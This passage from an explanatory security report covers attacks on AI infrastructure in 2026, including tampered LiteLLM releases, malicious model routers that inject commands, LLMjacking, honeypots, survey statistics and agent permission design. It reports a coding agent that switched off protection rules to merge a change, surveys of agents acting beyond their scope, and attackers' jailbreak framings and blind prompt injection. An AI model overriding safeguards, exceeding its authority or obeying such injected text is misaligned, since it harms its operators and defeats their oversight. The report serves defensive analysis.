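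The first of these, version 1.82.7, went up on 24 March at 10:39 UTC, and version 1.82.8 followed soon after. PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00. An advisory circulated by Openwall (2026) credits Callum McMahon of Futuresearch with reporting them.

The tampered versions searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and keys to other computers, and sent what they found to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. Some victims may never have chosen to install LiteLLM, because other agent tools and MCP servers include it as a component. Companies that had "pinned" LiteLLM, meaning they had set their systems to install one exact earlier version, were safe. So were users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with everything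 it needs to run.

At 95 million downloads a month, LiteLLM would normally be downloaded about 88,000 times in 40 minutes. That figure is a rough upper limit on the damage but a poor guide to the number of victims, because many of those downloads would have been of older, pinned versions, and one company's automated systems may download the same package hundreds of times a day.

### Who was affected, and who was arrested

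The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack might have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines (automated sequences that test and publish software). These are the most widely quoted figures for the attack. CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) warns that they are not a count of confirmed break-ins, and that the malicious code may not have run in every pipeline. SC Media repeats this warning but uses the word "impacted" in its headline.

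Police gave a lower figure for a wider set of attacks. At a press conference on 27 August, transcribed in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), the Australian Federal Police estimated that TeamPCP's code had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and enabled the theft of over half a million credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. These totals cover the group's whole campaign. The FBI's alert of 2 July, *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), lists Trivy, LiteLLM and two other tools among those the group modified, so LiteLLM's share of the totals is unknown.

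Police had charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences the day before the press conference, according to *Australian Police Charge Two Over TeamPCP Credential Theft* (Paganini, 2026). An FBI official described one of them as the group's alleged leader. These are allegations. The official declined to name the affected tools and referred reporters to the July alert. Police took about 100 terabytes of data from one address and expected to identify more victims as they went through it.

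Stolen credentials can still work after the thieves are arrested. The FBI says TeamPCP worked with other criminal groups and threatened to publish victims' data. The FBI expects such groups to use the stolen credentials long after the original theft. A company that installed a tampered version of a program therefore has to replace every credential the program could have read.

### A second tampered release in October

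On 21 October LiteLLM published another malicious version, this time through its own release process.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| First opening | A tampered scanner in the build system | A master key that still worked after appearing in public |
| Method of publication | Direct upload to PyPI | LiteLLM's own release process |
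| Time available on PyPI | About 40 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Official Docker images | Safe | Tampered versions available for about 2 hours 40 minutes |

The trouble began on 27 May, when a settings file containing a master key ended up in a public code repository. Wang reports that staff quickly noticed the mistake, removed the file and marked its keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. It still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when an intruder used it to enter the platform where LiteLLM ran agents. The intruder found the token with owner rights over the company's code there and used it to obtain two engineers' tokens.

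The intruder first tried to redirect the release process by proposing a change in the normal way, but could not get it approved. The intruder then used the owner's token to switch the restriction off. Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but that same week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to get fixes out faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The intruder started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

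A two-person rule like this protects a company from one dishonest or careless employee, but does little against a thief who has two people's credentials, because the system checks only that the tokens differ. Wang adds that the owner's token would have let the intruder remove the rule.

The October release also got past a safeguard that LiteLLM had introduced after March, a digital signature on its Docker images that let customers check where they came from. LiteLLM acknowledges in its incident reports that its own system built, signed and published the malicious version. A signature can prove that an image came from LiteLLM's release process, but not that nobody interfered with the process first.

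Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that LiteLLM 1.107.0 contained one program to steal credentials and another to let the attacker back in later. Both ran whenever any Python program started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. The first also collected passwords saved in browsers and the model providers' keys stored in the gateway's database, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) and Microsoft's *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) also identified the release as credential-stealing malware. Wang refers to the intruder only as a "threat actor", so this evidence does not support attributing the attack to TeamPCP.

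The FBI recommends waiting a set time, such as seven days, before installing any new package version. That wait would have kept out both of LiteLLM's tampered releases. But it would also delay security fixes, and attackers took less than a week to target LiteLLM's database flaw. A company that adopts the waiting period therefore needs a way to exempt urgent fixes.

### Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, attackers took customer records from hundreds of companies using only tokens that a supplier held. Unlike the LiteLLM attackers, they didn't have to get their code onto their victims' machines.

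Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, puts an AI chat assistant on a company's website. When a visitor asks about a product, Drift can record the enquiry in the company's customer database, which Salesforce hosts for many companies. Drift needs a token to access each company's database, and it stores these tokens so that it can work without anyone signing in.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from Salesforce customers between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesloft later traced the theft to its account on GitHub, a service for storing code, which the attackers had access to between March and June. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce.

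The stolen records included business contacts and the text of support requests. Google found that the attackers searched them for passwords and cloud keys, because customers sometimes paste these into a request for help. The internet services company Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the data stolen from it. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. The attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used some of them on 9 August to read mail in a small number of Google accounts.

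The attackers used stolen tokens, so they did not need to trick Drift's chat assistant or find a flaw in Salesforce. A second login step would not have stopped them either, because a token stands for a login that has already taken place. At Okta, which sells login services, the attempt failed even though the stolen token was valid, because Okta accepted connections to its Salesforce records only from approved network addresses.

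### A fake OpenAI repository

An attacker can also imitate a trusted supplier without breaking into it. In May 2026 a fake OpenAI repository appeared on Hugging Face, where anyone can open an account and publish models. A repository can contain programs as well as a model, and a program has the same access to the computer as the person who runs it.

The repository's download count is a poor guide to how many people it harmed. It counts requests for files, and a single script can make thousands of them. Many people also download a model without ever running it. The publisher of a fake has a reason to inflate the count, since a popular repository looks safer and is easier to find. Evidence that the files ran on particular machines would be a much better measure.

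### Middlemen that resell model access

Some developers buy access to models from a middleman called a router or relay. It passes requests to model providers as a company's AI gateway does, but the operator may be a stranger. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) describes developers using routers to reduce costs, reach many models with one key, or switch models when one fails. Some developers live where the providers restrict access.

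The connection to the router is encrypted, but the router has to decrypt each request before sending it on, so it can read everything that passes through, including any passwords in files the agent has opened. It can also change the model's answer. If the answer calls for installing a package, the router can substitute a malicious one, and the agent program has no original to compare it with. Liu, Shou and colleagues found in *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026) that no provider offered a way to verify that an answer had arrived unchanged.

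Researchers tested 428 routers. They bought access to 28 from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the method from the full paper. The researchers ran a coding agent through each router in a sandbox, carried out every command that came back and watched for suspicious effects. They also planted their own credentials, so that any later use would reveal a theft.

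| What the router did | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into the agent's commands | 1 | 8 |
| Led to later use of a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

Nine of the 428 routers, about 2%, inserted malicious code. This is a minimum for the sample, because some routers did so only under particular conditions. One started only after 50 requests. Another inserted code only when an agent was running commands without asking for approval and the project used one of two programming languages. Other routers may have had conditions that the researchers' tests never met. The tests would also have missed routers that kept copies of what they read but didn't use the planted credentials.

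The figures do not show whether paying makes a developer safer. One of the 28 paid routers was malicious, so the true rate for paid routers of this kind could be from about 0.1% to 18%. The 2% figure should not be applied to routers sold to large companies, because the study left those out and drew most of its sample from Chinese-language shops and communities.

Liu and colleagues also examined how an honest router can become dangerous. They deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on forums and messaging groups that router operators use, and set up poorly protected relay servers as decoys. Strangers used the key to generate 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text by which providers charge. The decoys handled about 2 billion more, because somebody had connected them to routes that real developers were using.

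Those developers could not have known that their work was passing through a researcher's server. Traffic from 440 coding sessions exposed 99 credentials, and in 401 of the sessions the agent was running commands without asking anyone. A developer chooses only the first router, which may forward requests to a second and a third. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* points out that any dishonest router along the route can alter the agent's commands.

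A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and found no confirmed cases of inserted malicious code in 3,332 responses. This is compatible with the earlier study, because if 2% of relays insert malicious code, a sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none of them. Wu and colleagues may also have missed malicious relays because they chose services with an English interface that accepted ordinary payment methods, and sent single requests without credentials worth stealing.

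The researchers did find other problems. Four relays returned requests to use tools after the researchers had explicitly switched tools off, though none did so when they repeated the test. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service counted for the same request. The researchers could check one of these relays' reports against their account balance, and it had charged them for the extra tokens. They could not tell whether the relay had added text to the request or only changed the count.

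Seven of the ten cheaper relays gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The samples are too small to rule out chance, and a difference doesn't prove that a relay had swapped in a cheaper model, since altered settings or instructions could also cause it.

### What attackers do with stolen AI access

Some thieves sell the access they steal. Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* reports that hackers are increasingly buying and reselling accounts for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told Axios that criminals had been trading stolen chatbot accounts since ChatGPT became popular in late 2022. They often obtain the logins with programs that copy saved passwords from infected computers. The traffic through Liu and colleagues' decoys shows that developers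 can end up using access nobody had paid for, though they may have thought they were using an ordinary service.

Other attackers use the access themselves and leave the owner with the bill, which is called LLMjacking. In one campaign that CrowdStrike observed, a criminal group with access to a company's AI account sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. If each request had cost one cent, the company would have owed about $2,000, and at that rate it would have reached a monthly spending limit of $10,000 in ten minutes. The actual cost depends on the model, the length of the requests and how many the provider answered. A daily check of spending would be too late to stop an attack this fast, but a limit on requests per minute could prevent most of the loss.

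Using a company's account also hides the attacker, because the provider sees a known customer. If the provider blocks the account for abuse, the customer loses access. Dana Simberkoff, chief risk officer at the software company AvePoint, told Axios that activity at odd hours is also less likely to raise suspicion, because people expect agents to run at any time.

A stolen login to a chat service usually exposes the employee's earlier conversations. A stolen API key generally lets a thief send new requests but not see the owner's old ones, so an attacker who wants to read a company's prompts would do better to control its gateway or a router it uses.

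To change what an agent does, an attacker needs control of either the place where its instructions are stored or the route its messages take. At McKinsey, CodeWall found that its agent could have rewritten Lilli's stored system prompts. The nine malicious routers instead altered commands on their way back from the model, so anyone who checked the agent's stored instructions would have seen nothing unusual.

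Attackers who break into a gateway often want more than AI keys. *InferD* (2026) describes decoy servers, one of which imitated LiteLLM and received 601 requests from three sources. The attackers tried to run a program that looked for about 80 kinds of named credential, including keys for cloud services, Slack and the payment company Stripe as well as for OpenAI and Anthropic.

In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent that combines several of these uses. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The agent's operators mistook it for a working model and sent it their full instructions and descriptions of about 74 tools.

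The model's instructions were to search the internet for new targets, break into them, steal databases and credentials, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. The model could continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking for human approval. The operators wanted a stranger's model to plan the attacks while its owner paid for the computing. They were looking for model servers that anyone could use, company gateways, neglected test systems and MCP servers.

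The attackers also tried to persuade the model not to refuse. One passage presented reading passwords and keys as ordinary development work, and another cast the model as a fictional companion for whom refusing would be a betrayal. A provider's safety training might still lead a commercial model to refuse, but a company that runs its own model without such training, and leaves it open to the internet, doesn't have that protection.

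The decoy recorded the instructions but did not carry them out, so Symantec's finding shows what the operators intended, not how many companies they broke into. The decoy also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were scans for model servers, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for exposed settings files, and should not be attributed to this agent.

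## How common are these problems, and how good are the numbers?

No reliable figure exists for how often company agents exceed their authority, or how often attackers take over the systems around models. Counting the publicly known cases does not give one, because nobody knows how many others stayed private. Broader figures come from surveys, security product records, decoy servers and internet scans. Most of the organisations behind these figures sell protection against the problem they measured.

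### What 1,100 decision-makers reported

Results from a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets began to appear in October 2026. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% now let AI make some decisions and take some actions that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. This category is broad, since a company could give the same answer whether its agent approves small expenses or changes live systems.

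Illumio published the survey, according to Lagonsin's *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (2026). The company sells software that limits how far an intruder can spread through a network, and it calls itself "the breach containment company" in *Lateral Movement in Cyberattacks Continues to Evade Detection* (2025).

Its most alarming result is that 76% of organisations had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. Lagonsin gives the main components:

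| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| AI made a recommendation that would have created a security risk if followed | 35% |
| An AI agent or tool connected to systems without security approval | 26% |
| AI accessed data it should not have reached | 24% |
| AI produced or triggered an unauthorised action | 24% |

The most common answer concerns bad advice, which does no harm unless somebody acts on it, as an employee at Meta did. The other three are closer to authority failures, though an employee may have made some of the unapproved connections. Because respondents could report more than one problem, the share of organisations with at least one of these three could be anywhere from 26%, if the same people reported all three, to 74%, if nobody reported more than one. Illumio could show the exact share by publishing how many respondents gave each combination of answers.

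Chance has little to do with this uncertainty. For a random sample of 1,100 people and a result near 50%, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,100), or about 3 percentage points. For the 76% it is about 2.5 points. (Results for a single market would be much rougher. With about 110 respondents in each, the margin would be 9 points.)

The formula assumes that every decision-maker was equally likely to take part, which can be far from true. Suppose half of all companies have had a problem with AI, and people at those companies are twice as likely to answer a questionnaire about AI security. Two-thirds of the answers would then report a problem, which is 17 points too high. Surveying ten times as many people would cut the margin of error to less than 1 point, but the result would still be 17 points too high.

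### Why other surveys range from 39% to 99%

Other surveys give very different figures. The security company Palo Alto Networks found the highest, with 99% of respondents having had at least one attack on their AI systems within a year. The lowest figure is in Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* (2026), which the security company Netskope offers on its website.

Four more surveys fall in between. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers one by the security company Trellix, and *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) covers one by ServiceNow, which sells business software. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers one by the research firm EMA, and *Unexpected AI Agent Activity Reported by Nearly Half of Organizations* (Campus Technology, 2026) covers one by Salt Security,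 another security company.

| Survey and sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | At least one attack on AI systems | 99% |
| Trellix, 600 heads of security | "Insider risk" from AI agents | 95% |
| ServiceNow, UK firms | An "agentic security incident" | 88% |
| Illumio, 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | An AI-related security issue or warning sign | 76% |
| EMA, enterprises | An agent acting beyond its intended scope | 65% |
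| Salt Security, security and technology professionals | A confirmed or suspected unintended, unexpected or unauthorised action | Nearly half |
| Cybersecurity Insiders, 1,253 cybersecurity professionals | An AI-related near-miss with data exposure | 39% |

Much of the spread may come from how the questions were worded. Automated scans reach almost every server on the internet, so if respondents counted failed attempts as attacks, the 99% figure could be accurate but of very little use to a company judging its own risk. Salt Security's respondents could include actions they only suspected, and an "unexpected" action may be harmless. The table is not a ranking of how bad things are at different companies, and an average of its rows would be misleading.

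The surveys also differ in whom they questioned. AAP, an Australian news agency, reported on an Economist Enterprise study supported by Rubrik, which sells tools for monitoring agents and undoing their mistakes. All 804 respondents worked at organisations that had annual revenue of at least $500 million and already used agents. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) uses a survey, commissioned by the login company, of 292 executives and 492 office workers. All the office workers had used AI in the previous three months. Such samples make sense for studying companies that use agents, but a headline about "organisations" leaves out the restriction.

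Sponsors influence which figures readers compare. SailPoint, which sells identity security, surveyed 340 senior leaders and found that 79% of enterprises ran agents in production and 2% had identity security tools designed specifically to govern them. Sugue (2026), in *SailPoint warns of 40-to-1 gap in AI agent security*, reports that the company announced these findings together with updates to its own products. The "40-to-1 gap" is a better measure of specialised product sales than of safety, because a company that limits its agents well with ordinary access controls could still fall outside the 2%.

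Some comparisons within a single survey are informative even when its sponsor has a commercial interest in the results. In Illumio's survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI accesses data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The same people answered both questions, so a skewed sample cannot explain the difference. At least 35% claimed visibility without claiming they could see and audit every action.

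In other surveys, too, fewer organisations report visibility when the question sets a higher standard. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* describes a Rubrik survey of more than 1,600 leaders in which only 23% reported full visibility into the agents they had running, and Rubrik thought even that figure was probably too high. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a Palo Alto Networks report in which organisations had difficulty reconstructing what agents had done. A company with that difficulty will struggle to answer a survey about unauthorised actions accurately, because it may report none either when none occurred or when it missed them.

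### What agents did when nobody attacked

Security products that monitor agents record what happened, so their data doesn't depend on people's memory. *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) describes data from Pluto Security, which monitors AI use inside companies. In September and October 2026, Pluto logged 74,037 findings of medium risk or higher in conversations with AI. Of these, 55% were tool misuse, in which an agent used tools it had legitimately been given in a way that put data or systems at risk. Less than 1% were prompt injections that hijacked an agent's goal.

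In one case, a developer asked a coding agent to merge a change into a project, but the project's protection rules blocked the merge. The agent switched the rules off, merged the change and switched them back on. It already had the necessary permission, whereas the intruder at LiteLLM used a stolen token to switch off a restriction in October.

Pluto's data supports the view that most trouble with agents starts without an attacker, as do the deletions at Replit and PocketOS. But the 55% is a share of findings, not of agents or tasks, so it could stay the same even if the total number of findings doubled. The share attributed to prompt injection may also be too low, because a monitoring tool can recognise a dangerous command more easily than a hidden instruction that an agent has followed.

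The rates per session are more useful because they have a denominator. In September, Pluto's automated ratings put these shares of sessions at medium risk or higher:

| What the session produced | Share rated medium risk or higher |
|---|---|
| Code | 10.2% |
| Automations or agents | 10.6% |
| Other output, such as documents or messages | 3.2% |

If a company with 1,000 coding sessions a month resembled Pluto's customers, it could expect about 102 of them to get such a rating. Pluto's software rates the risk of a conversation, and many risky conversations presumably end without damage, so 102 ratings do not mean 102 incidents. AISI's 8%, by contrast, counted test runs in which agents had acted against outsiders.

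Yotam Perkal, Pluto's director of security research, told Zorz that risk depends more on what people build in a conversation than on who they are. The table shows that what they build matters, but Pluto has not broken its findings down by role, so it has published no evidence that this matters more than who builds it. A breakdown by role would be useful because, in the median organisation Pluto monitors, 55% of the people who use coding agents are not developers.

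In Pluto's data, 94% of organisations with heavy agent use had at least one session with permission prompts switched off, so the agent could run commands without asking. Heavy use means at least 1,000 sessions a month that report this setting. The 94% doesn't show what share of sessions ran without prompts, and that share could be very small. If an organisation has exactly 1,000 sessions and each has the same independent 0.28% chance of running without prompts, or about three in a thousand, the chance of at least one such session is 94% (1 − 0.9972^1,000 ≈ 0.94). The true share may be far higher.

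The other figure is that an agent deleted a folder and everything in it on 47% of the machines where Pluto had raised a critical alert. Programmers routinely delete whole folders, for example to clear out temporary files. The 47% also excludes machines without a critical alert, and Pluto treats these cases as pattern matches, not confirmed attacks.

A smaller set of observed data comes from Reco, a security company that examined anonymised records from 62 large enterprises. Four in five AI tools there operated without oversight by the IT department (Lagonsin, 2026, *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds*). Because this figure is based on a count of tools, a program that one employee tried once may count for as much as an assistant that thousands use every day.

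### What decoy servers can show

A honeypot is a decoy that looks like a real, poorly protected system. It has no legitimate users, so nearly everything that reaches it is a scan, an attack or a mistake, and its owner can watch what visitors try to do. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* describes how security researchers placed decoy AI services with several cloud providers and in several regions. A visitor that tries all of them is probably scanning the whole internet, while activity that reaches only one is more likely to have a particular target.

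For 90 days, Wiz ran decoys that imitated the LiteLLM gateway, the Ollama program for running models, the ChromaDB database for retrieval systems and several tools for building agents. It recorded attacks on the gateway's MCP functions and attempts at what it calls blind prompt injection. In these attempts, the attackers could not see the agent's reply, so they tried to make the agent contact an internet address they controlled, which would show them that it had obeyed. When this succeeded, they then installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

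Wiz did not capture the wording of these prompts, but reconstructed it from the programs that ran afterwards and from published methods. There is better evidence that some attackers knew the software well. Some looked for LiteLLM's master key in the running program's memory, where a general search for password files would have missed it, and one hid a mining program in a folder with a name that AI coding tools use.

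Wiz's findings on injection attempts and Pluto's figure of less than 1% can both be right. Wiz watched strangers approach decoys on the open internet, while Pluto looked at conversations inside companies, where most agents work on tasks from employees.

Wiz does not report how many decoys it ran or how many attacks they received, and its post ends by recommending its own products. Even with those numbers, the study could not show how many companies had fallen victim, because Wiz left its decoys open on purpose, while a real company may have installed the update or kept its gateway off the internet. Microsoft's investigations confirm that attackers do get into real gateways, but they cover only three cases and can't show how often this happens.

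When decoy studies do give a total, it can also mislead, because a few busy scanners can account for most of the attacks. The security company GreyNoise recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions against decoy AI systems. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Deployments Targeted in 91,000+ Attack Sessions*, two internet addresses produced 80,469 of them in 11 days, or about 88%. Whoever used those addresses tried more than 70 points of access to language models, apparently looking for badly configured servers. One operator could have been behind both. GreyNoise thought a separate campaign, from 62 addresses in 27 countries, might be the work of researchers seeking rewards for finding flaws. The total is therefore very weak evidence of how many criminals are interested in AI systems.

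### What internet scans count

Scanners look for real systems, which brings them closer to companies' actual exposure. In September 2026, Paganini, in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reported that researchers at Mysterium VPN, which sells private internet connections, had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. An endpoint is an address where a program accepts requests. Only 2% had what the researchers call an HTTP authentication gate, which comes to about 735 endpoints. (Because 2% is a rounded figure, the number could be anywhere from about 550 to 920.)

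The other 98% were not necessarily open to strangers. HTTP authentication is a check that a web server makes before it sends anything. Some programs instead show their own login page, or list their models openly but require a key to use one.

Intruder, a company that sells security scanning, tested access more directly. It sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% replied without requiring a login. This is a more reliable minimum, because a reply proves that a stranger could use the model. Some of the servers that did not reply may also have been open but switched off or too slow.

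Intruder calls its result part of an upward trend because Cisco had found 18% in September 2025, but the two percentages have different denominators. Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025) reports that Cisco's scan covered just over 1,100 Ollama servers. About 20% hosted models that strangers could use, and the other 80% had no models available. Cisco's total therefore included servers without a model, which Intruder excluded. Among servers with a model, the open share may well have been higher in Cisco's scan than in Intruder's.

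Scans also don't show who owns a server. OffSeq's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* summarises another count, which is nearly five times as large as Mysterium's and includes home connections as well as cloud servers. TechInformed reports that this mixture of consumer networks, rented servers and clouds makes it hard to establish who is responsible. Many exposed endpoints may belong to hobbyists running a model on a home computer. Attackers can still use such a machine at its owner's expense, but it probably doesn't hold a company's customer records.

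A scan of AI gateways is more relevant to large organisations, since hobbyists have less need for a server that manages keys for many users. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that Wiz found 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways, of which 294 (9.6%) accepted the example administrator key. Anyone who knew that key could have taken control of those 294.

This figure has a clear numerator and denominator, and the test behind it gives an unambiguous result. But it covers only gateways that Wiz could reach from the internet, and a company careful enough to keep its gateway private has probably also changed the key. Some of the 294 may also be other researchers' decoys, which could look just like neglected servers. Wiz's own honeypots included gateways that accepted the example key.

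### What a count of agents would add

Suppose companies had to report every case where an agent changed, deleted or disclosed something without authority, along with the number of agents they used. One company reports 12 incidents in a year among 6,000 agents, and another reports 3 among 500. The first has four times as many incidents, but its rate is 2 per 1,000 agents, compared with 6 per 1,000 at the second.

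Even then, it would be too early to call the second company less safe. With so few incidents, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 3.5 per 1,000 at the first company and 1 to 18 at the second. A company with 300 agents and no incidents could still have an underlying rate of up to about 1 per 100. Combining reports from hundreds of companies would narrow these ranges enough to compare, for instance, agents on shared service accounts and agents with their own limited credentials. It would also show whether the rate was rising or companies were just using more agents.

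Incidents per agent is an imperfect measure, because one agent may do a single task a month and another thousands a day. Fifty running copies could also count as one agent or as fifty. Reports would need to include the number of tasks, and everyone would have to use the same definition of an incident. That definition should exclude, for example, a bad recommendation that nobody followed.

Companies with better monitoring would still report more incidents and might look worse for it. In Illumio's survey, about half of the organisations could not audit every action, so their reports would be incomplete even if they were honest. If Rubrik's 23% is roughly right, most companies do not know about all the agents they are running, so in their first returns they would also have to estimate the number of agents, which is the denominator for any incident rate.

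## How can a company limit what an agent may do?

A company doesn't need to know how often agents go wrong to limit the damage one could do. Identity specialists recommend a design that starts with a register of agents. Each agent gets credentials that expire quickly, and authority shrinks each time one agent hands work to another. A separate service checks each action against the company's rules, and the model never handles a reusable key.

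### Identities, tokens and keys

Kasselman and colleagues propose giving every agent exactly one identifier and a credential that proves the identifier belongs to it. The top recommendation in the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) is to give agents separate identities. The foundation wants each credential linked to both the agent's software and the person or organisation the agent works for, and it wants every log entry to include that link.

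The register should also name a human owner for each agent, who reviews its access and shuts it down when nobody needs it. Otherwise an agent can keep running long after the person who set it up has changed jobs. Booth and colleagues list a standard called SCIM as a possible way to create, update and cancel agents' identities across many systems, so the owner would not have to do this by hand in each one.

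An old agent's identifier should not pass to a new one. Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, proposes identifiers that nobody can reassign. If a platform reused an identifier, the new agent could inherit permissions that somebody had forgotten to remove from the old one.

The OpenID Foundation says tokens should expire within minutes for most of an agent's work. If a thief copies a ten-minute token at a random moment in its life, the token will work for another five minutes on average. A four-month token, like those the foundation's members have seen in use, will work for about another 60 days.

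A short token lifetime does not stop an intruder who controls the running program, because the intruder can request a new token whenever the old one expires. It also complicates long jobs, because an agent that works for hours may need a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new tokens. A refresh token is much more useful to a thief than a short-lived one. Bhushan advises companies never to pass refresh tokens to the model.

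A valid token shows what the agent may do in general, but some rules depend on the circumstances. A shop may allow a refund on Tuesday but forbid it on Wednesday because someone has since flagged the order as fraudulent. In the proposed design, the refund server therefore queries a policy service before it acts. The query specifies who is making the request, what they want to do and to what, and the circumstances. The refund server then carries out or refuses the request, depending on the policy service's response.

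This arrangement lets a company change a rule once instead of in every application. It also keeps the rules where the agent cannot edit them, provided the agent's account doesn't have permission to. The coding agent in Pluto's data had permission to switch off the rule that blocked it.

The policy service protects only the routes that pass through it. If the agent finds the database password, it can bypass both the refund server and the policy check. To prevent this, Bhushan recommends a broker, a program that stands between the model and the credentials. When the model's output calls for a refund, the broker waits for the policy service to approve it, then adds a short-lived credential and sends the request on.

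The broker has to run outside the agent's sandbox. A coding agent can open files and print the settings of programs around it, so it can find a key stored beside it even if nobody puts that key in a prompt. The PocketOS agent found its token in an ordinary file. But a broker gathers keys in one place, as an AI gateway does, so it needs the same protection.

### The permission formula

An agent should be able to do only what the user may do, what the agent itself may do and what the task calls for. As a formula:

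**effective permission = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's grant**

The symbol ∩ stands for the intersection, which contains only what appears in all three. When the agent hands work to a helper, the same calculation starts from the agent's effective permission instead of the user's rights:

**helper's permission = agent's effective permission ∩ helper's rights ∩ helper's grant**

An intersection can only remove permissions, so the helper always has a subset of the agent's permissions, however many agents the work passes through.

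Suppose a shop manager who may refund anyone up to £5,000 asks an agent to deal with one customer's broken kettle. The agent's register entry lets it refund up to £500, and a second agent looks up the order for it.

| | Refunds | Orders it can read | Customers | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's rights | Up to £5,000 | All | Anyone | None |
| Agent's rights | Up to £500 | All | Anyone | None |
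| Task's grant | Up to £200 | The kettle order | One | Ten minutes |
| **Agent's effective permission** | Up to £200 | The kettle order | One | Ten minutes |
| **Helper's permission** | None | The kettle order | One | What is left of the ten minutes |

In this example the task's grant is the tightest of the three, but that won't always be so. If an employee with a £50 refund limit had started the same task, the formula would have set the agent's limit at £50.

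Including the user's rights deals with the confused deputy problem. An employee who asks an agent for everybody's salary gets nothing, because the employee's own rights do not cover the personnel database. In the invented company with 60 employees and one shared agent, this part of the formula removes all 540 surplus routes. The task's grant then limits the other 180 to those that current tasks need.

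Some agents, such as one that checks stock every night, work without a user. The formula then has only two parts, the agent's own rights and the task's grant, so both need more care.

### What a stolen token or a misled agent could do

Suppose the shop always sends refunds to the card the customer paid with. The harm would then depend on what the attacker had obtained:

| What goes wrong | What becomes possible |
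|---|---|
| A thief learns the manager's password | Refunds of up to £5,000 to any customer, until the company notices |
| A thief copies the agent's token | Refunds of up to £200 to one customer, and a look at that customer's order, for at most ten minutes |
| A thief copies the helper's token | A look at one order, for at most ten minutes |
| A customer's email misleads the agent | A refund of up to £200 to that customer, even if the shop owes less |

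If the £200 limit in the second row applies to each refund and not to the whole task, a thief who sent one request per second for ten minutes could make 600 refunds, worth £120,000, without breaking the rule. The thief would have to be the customer or an accomplice, because only the customer would receive the money. The formula does not add up the actions, so somebody has to build in a running total or make the token work only once.

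*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a short-lived token that carries the details of a request from one internal service to the next, and warns that such tokens could be reused. Each token has a unique number, so a service can refuse a token whose number it has seen before. But this is not always practical, for example when several copies of the service run without sharing their records.

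Another standard, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), makes a copied token useless by itself. The agent program keeps a private key that it never sends, and uses it to sign each request. A thief who finds the token in a log cannot produce the signature. DPoP does not help if the thief controls the machine that holds the key. It also does not help if the agent follows instructions hidden in an email, because the real program will sign the resulting requests too.

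If the kettle cost £60 and a misled agent refunds £200, the shop loses £140. An instruction to refund every order from the past year would fail at the first order from another customer.

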